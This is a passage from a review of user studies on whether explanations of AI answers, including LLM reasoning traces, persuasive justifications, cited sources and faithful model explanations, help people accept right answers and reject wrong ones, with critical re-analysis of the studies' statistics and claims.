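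The result is therefore evidence against using agreement to predict what users will accept. Three explanations with agreement scores less than two points apart led to acceptance rates between 10% and 88%, and the explanation with the highest score had the lowest rate. The result does not show that users don't care whether an explanation is correct, because the students had no way to check. Someone who reads that a model relies on missed court dates, and sees no sign that it uses race, has a sensible reason to think better of it. However carefully the students read the rules, they could not have learned from them what had been left out.

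Only about ten students saw each version, so the figure of 9.1% represents a single person. The paper's headline claim that the misleading explanation made trust 9.8 times as likely is therefore very imprecise, though the gap between about 10% and 70 or 88% is too large to dismiss. The students were not practising lawyers or judges, and their answers had no consequences. The experiment measured their stated trust in the model, but not whether they would have accepted its decision about a particular defendant.

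Six other students could explore several explanations of the same model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish how well this approach works, but it seems a more promising remedy than telling people to be careful, because it let the students see information that the misleading rules had left out.

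### Faithful explanations that people misread

People can also form false beliefs about a model from a true explanation. Xuan and colleagues tested this with 200 people and two models simple enough to explain with perfect fidelity, a decision tree and a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability). The models predicted whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation of one of the models:

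- a chart of how important each feature was to the model
- a map of how the prediction changed when two features varied
- a sentence about the smallest change that would alter the result
- the model itself, as a tree or a set of equations.

For every explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement was about something the explanation showed, and the other was about something it left open. For example, an importance chart might show that a model relies heavily on a person's blood sugar, but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk. A participant who marks a statement about the direction as true has assumed something the chart does not show.

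People understood the charts and maps better than the other two kinds of explanation, but also drew more unsupported conclusions from them. Participants who drew such conclusions were more confident in their answers than those who recognised that the explanation did not settle the question.

The scoring may exaggerate how much safer the difficult explanations are. The right answer to every statement about missing information was "cannot infer", which is also a natural choice for someone confused by an equation. Such a person would count as having recognised the explanation's limits. This could also explain why people who gave the right answer were less confident.

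Participants received a fixed payment and had no medical decision to make. The study measured what they believed the explanations showed, not whether they trusted the models or would have followed their predictions. Since every explanation was faithful, the mistakes came from how participants read them. A patient could believe an accurate chart, draw a false conclusion from it about how the model would respond to a change in diet, and act on that conclusion. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits alongside it, or adding a second explanation that supplies what the first leaves out.

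## Experiments that compare users' acceptance with whether the decision was right

When researchers use questions with known answers, they can check whether an explanation helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Discrimination, introduced in the first section, is the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, use another measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let $p_A$ again be the AI's accuracy, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the shares of its right and wrong answers that a person accepts. Then

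$$\text{false trust}=\frac{(1-p_A)\,\beta}{p_A\,\alpha+(1-p_A)\,\beta}$$

If the AI is right half the time, this reduces to $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Someone who accepts everything has false trust equal to the AI's error rate, so false trust depends on the AI as well as the person.

A person's false trust can fall without them getting better at spotting errors. Suppose someone accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones from an AI that is right half the time. Their false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 45%. If an explanation leads them to accept 80% of the right answers, their false trust drops to 38%, although they still accept half of the wrong ones.

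### Exam problems too hard to check

Palod and colleagues studied how explanations affect people who cannot work out the answer themselves. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, and recruited high-school graduates, who would know the basics but not enough to solve most of the problems.

Each participant judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were correct. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI was right on four and wrong on four. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger pool. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

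The answers came from DeepSeek-R1, whose full reasoning trace is available. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini
- the answer with an argument that it was correct, written by another model, DeepSeek V3
- the answer with arguments for and against it, also by DeepSeek V3.

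The last column of the table is the share of responses in which participants said the text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (points) | False trust | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 56.5% |
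| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 72.4% |

People who saw only the answer did little better than guessing, as the researchers had intended. Because half the answers were wrong, the share of correct judgements is 50% plus half the discrimination. That is about 53% for this group and 60% for the groups that saw traces or arguments on both sides.

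### What the tables support

Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", and write that these significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Their table contradicts this, since false trust was highest with the answer alone and lower in all four other conditions. In a footnote they attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but that would also mean the explanations supplied something these participants lacked.

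The result for traces is especially hard to reconcile with the summary. People who saw traces accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer (75.0% against 60.4%), but almost the same share of wrong ones (54.0% against 54.2%). The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but it raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points. The paper also describes arguments for and against as the only condition in which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone, but people who saw summaries of the trace also did both.

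However, these differences may be due to chance. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so its 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. The margin is about 13 or 14 points for discrimination, which combines two such rates, and about 19 points for the difference in discrimination between two conditions. Traces and two-sided arguments each improved discrimination by about 15 points over the answer alone, which is less than that 19-point margin. These margins are rough estimates because the calculation assumes that the judgements are independent, although each person made eight.

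The paper's appendix reports regressions that allow for differences between people and between problems. They compare every other condition with the one that presents arguments for and against, but never compare traces, summaries or one-sided arguments with the answer alone. The paper therefore does not test its claim of a significant increase in false trust.

Two of the regression results favour arguments on both sides. Compared with people who saw two-sided arguments, people who saw only the answer had significantly lower odds of judging it correctly (p = 0.032), and people who saw a one-sided argument had 1.7 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017). However, the appendix's intervals for the simple differences between these conditions both include zero. The appendix reports 15 comparisons and mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. Traces and two-sided arguments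 led to practically equal shares of correct judgements (p = 0.93).

Participants had also said beforehand whether they could solve each problem. When they said they could not, they judged correctly most often with traces (58.9%), followed by summaries (57.0%), arguments for and against (56.7%), one-sided arguments (51.2%) and the answer alone (46.7%). Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time did best with arguments for and against (64.0%). These results give some support to the advice to show both sides, but only weak evidence that it works better than showing a trace.

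### Feeling that one understands the answer

Participants most often said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer (83.0% of responses, compared with 56.5% for the trace). But DeepSeek V3 wrote that argument after being given R1's answer and told to explain why it was correct. It had no access to R1's computation, so the argument was not evidence of how R1 reached the answer. R1 did produce the trace while working towards its answer, although in hint tests such traces have often omitted what changed an answer.

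Readability may explain much of this difference. A trace can fill a page with false starts and repeated checks, whereas the argument was a tidy solution of at most 250 words. But someone who chose an explanation method by these ratings would pick the text least connected to the model's decision.

The published percentages also make it possible to work out how people judged answers when they did and did not find the text helpful.

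| Text shown | Rated helpful? | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Yes | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 4 |
| Reasoning trace | No | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 | 30 |
| Arguments for and against | Yes | 53 of 73 | 30 of 66 | 27 |
| Arguments for and against | No | 12 of 23 | 15 of 30 | 2 |

People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. Among people shown arguments on both sides, those who found the text helpful were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These results fit Palod and colleagues' view of the two formats better than their overall figures do. However, participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong. The groups are also small.

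Palod and colleagues did not measure the fidelity of any of the texts, so their experiment can show which kind of text helped people judge the answers, but not whether a more faithful trace would have helped more.

### When the person and the AI are equally good

Many earlier studies found that explanations made people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues point out that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than a person working with it. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, they become more accurate just by accepting more of its answers.

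Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's ability to that of their participants. The AI correctly classified 84% of 50 reviews as positive or negative and correctly answered 65% of 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. In pilot studies of the same tasks, people working without the AI scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people for the three tasks and kept about 100 in each condition after screening. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy above what they could reach by simply following the AI.

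Every participant who had AI help saw the AI's answer and a number showing its confidence, and some groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations were words highlighted by LIME or phrases chosen by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, they were short written arguments.

People who saw only the AI's confidence figure judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, more than the AI (84%) or unaided people in the main study (82%). When they also saw LIME highlights for the AI's answer, they judged 88% correctly, which was not a significant difference. Explanations also produced no significant gain over the confidence figure on the other two tasks.

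The overall figures combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations increase acceptance whether or not the AI is right, but on the book reviews, highlights for the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% over the confidence figure when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people. Participants also learned after every review whether they had been right, so they may have become more sceptical of the AI.

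This experiment did not test fidelity. The researchers chose the combination of network and LIME because human judges had ranked its explanations highest, which is a test of plausibility. Neither the phrases that a researcher picked by hand nor the arguments about the logic questions came from the network. The researchers condensed those arguments from an exam-preparation book or wrote their own.

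Replacing LIME highlights with hand-picked phrases, in otherwise identical conditions, did not significantly change accuracy, but more participants found the explanations useful. On the beer reviews, 53% rated the hand-picked phrases useful, compared with 38% for LIME, and on the book reviews 50% did, compared with 40%. When participants who saw explanations described how they had used the AI, only about 5% mentioned using the explanation to check its reasoning.

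### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the kind of answer that chatbots give by default, with supporting details and sometimes links to sources. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from an imaginary chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came with an explanation, three sources, both or neither, and each participant saw all four combinations with both right and wrong answers.

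| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because the researchers kept only questions that more than half of pilot study participants had answered incorrectly, so the incorrect answer usually seemed correct.

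Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, and the table supports this. It does not show that explanations made people worse at telling the two apart. Acceptance rose by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones, so the gap between them grew by 6.4 points in favor of right answers, with a margin of error of about 9. The one-sided arguments about exam problems had a similar effect (13.6 and 3.8 points). True claims may be easier to argue for convincingly than false ones, in which case even an explanation written to persuade would give users a little information about whether the claim is true.

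Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. For the question about Brazil, Theta answered "yes" and then put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which is about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% with a consistent one. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, so something else about the three questions might account for part of the difference. But 19 participants wrote that they disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself.

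Unlike explanations, sources on their own raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant. Adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers back up from 68.2% to 76.9%. Perhaps people who have read a satisfying explanation feel less need to open a link, but the drop in clicking was small (from 28% to about 24%) and not statistically significant.

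Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. The sources in the study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not always true of links from chatbots.

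Kim and colleagues say they make no assumption about whether their explanations describe how the model reached its answer. They produced the explanations by giving ChatGPT a right or wrong answer and asking why it was correct. Their participants may not have understood the difference between justifying an answer and describing how the model reached it. In a preliminary study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine took its responses to be at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. The three who strongly disagreed all knew a lot about language models.

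Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied users' general impression of accuracy rather than their acceptance of particular answers. According to Palod and colleagues, the study compared users' confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence, and found that users overestimated accuracy when they saw the default explanations. Such overestimation could lead people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, as happened in the experiments with one-sided explanations.

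### Explanations that admit a response's faults

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, studied a system that retrieves documents and writes an answer from them. They showed crowd workers two responses to the same question. One used relevant documents that covered the topic well. The other covered only one aspect or came from the language model's memory without documents. Workers said which response they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and answered again.

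The explanations truthfully described where each response came from or what it left out. For example, the explanation of a weak response might be that it had "no traceable origin". Workers trusted the better response more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, and in 165 with them. In 69 comparisons, workers switched from favouring the worse response to the better one.

This is the most encouraging result for true explanations, but the study's design and small sample weaken it. The explanations stated outright which response had a fault, and workers always saw them second, so many could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

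The study also did not measure acceptance of right and wrong answers. Workers chose between two responses rather than deciding whether to accept one, and a response without documents can be correct. Every explanation was also true by design. Without a group that saw false explanations, the study can't show whether workers responded to the truth of the labels or would have believed any label. A system that labeled the better response "no traceable origin" might have shifted their choices just as much toward the worse one.

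### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a person decide a particular case only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI says whether a maze has a route to the exit, and explains a "yes" by drawing the route. Finding a route may take a long search, but anyone can check a drawn route by following it. A person can then accept the answers whose routes work and spend time only on the mazes where the AI failed. The pair can therefore do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

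How much a drawn route helps the user depends on the exact question. If the route runs through a wall, the user knows that the explanation is bad, but another route may still exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them does little to answer it, but the shortest routes to all three would let the user compare them.

Fok and Weld contrast two tasks in which the AI highlights text. If someone asks where Einstein was born, and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader has to read the rest to learn that the reviewer hated the film. The highlight may accurately show what influenced the AI without showing that its answer is right.

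They support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, people and the AI together did not do better. In the remaining three they did, but showing people the AI's answers and confidence scores without explanations had the same effect.

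The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld used their own judgment to decide which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. They also treat verification as a matter of degree that depends on the user's knowledge and the design of the screen. This is realistic, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one could say afterwards that almost any explanation that helped had made verification easier.

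The later experiments fit the theory fairly well. Sources let people check an answer, and a contradiction lets them reject an explanation even if they know nothing about the subject. The results for traces are less clear. Someone with enough training can check a mathematical derivation, and the exam participants had some training. They may have verified a few steps, or the traces for wrong answers may have looked more muddled.

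### Why fidelity alone does not secure good decisions

Fok and Weld conclude that for an isolated decision, fidelity matters less than verifiability. For example, a person may guess an answer and construct a proof afterwards. The proof doesn't describe how they found the answer, but others can still use it to check the answer. In contrast, a list of the thousands of weights in a large linear model may be perfectly faithful but useless for checking any one answer.

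A short calculation shows what an explanation has to do to help someone tell right decisions from wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees explanation $E$ should update the odds that the decision is right as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid E)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{right})}{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction compares how often the explanation appears with right decisions to how often it appears with wrong ones. If it appears equally often with both, the fraction is 1 and the reader learns nothing from it about whether this decision is right.

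The loan model gives that result. "Postcode" is a true explanation of every approval, whether or not the applicant repays. If 80% of approved applicants repay, a loan officer who reads "postcode" beside an approval should still put the chance of repayment at 80%. By contrast, the random punctuation in the first section's imaginary system was a false explanation, but users could tell from it exactly which answers to reject.

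A faithful explanation can help a user catch an AI's mistake only when the mistake shows up in the reasons, and Fok and Weld think such cases are rare. Such an explanation can also make a decision worse if the user rejects a right answer because the reason for it was bad. Even a user who is right to distrust the reason has to solve the problem from the beginning.

Discrimination also has limits as a standard. Two loan applicants may be identical on paper and receive the same recommendation, yet one repays and the other defaults. No explanation could have helped a loan officer accept one recommendation and reject the other. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever judgment was more likely to be right, their own or the AI's, given what was known at the time. This objection matters less for exam problems and factual questions, whose answers are already settled,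 than for loans or bail.

People who can always tell whether an AI is right may still make wrong decisions, because after rejecting a wrong answer they have to find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two such people, Avery and Blake, sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right 10% of the time. With the AI, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, and Blake's rises from 50% to only 55%.

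None of the experiments in this section computed an explanation's fidelity, unlike the earlier experiment in which users accepted an accurate tweet classifier's mistakes. They therefore can't show whether more faithful explanations would have led to better choices. They also don't rule out a possibility that Fok and Weld allow for, that people may learn from faithful explanations, over many decisions, where an AI is reliable. The loan officer learns nothing about one applicant from the explanation "postcode", but after seeing it beside every approval, she may ask the bank to replace the model.
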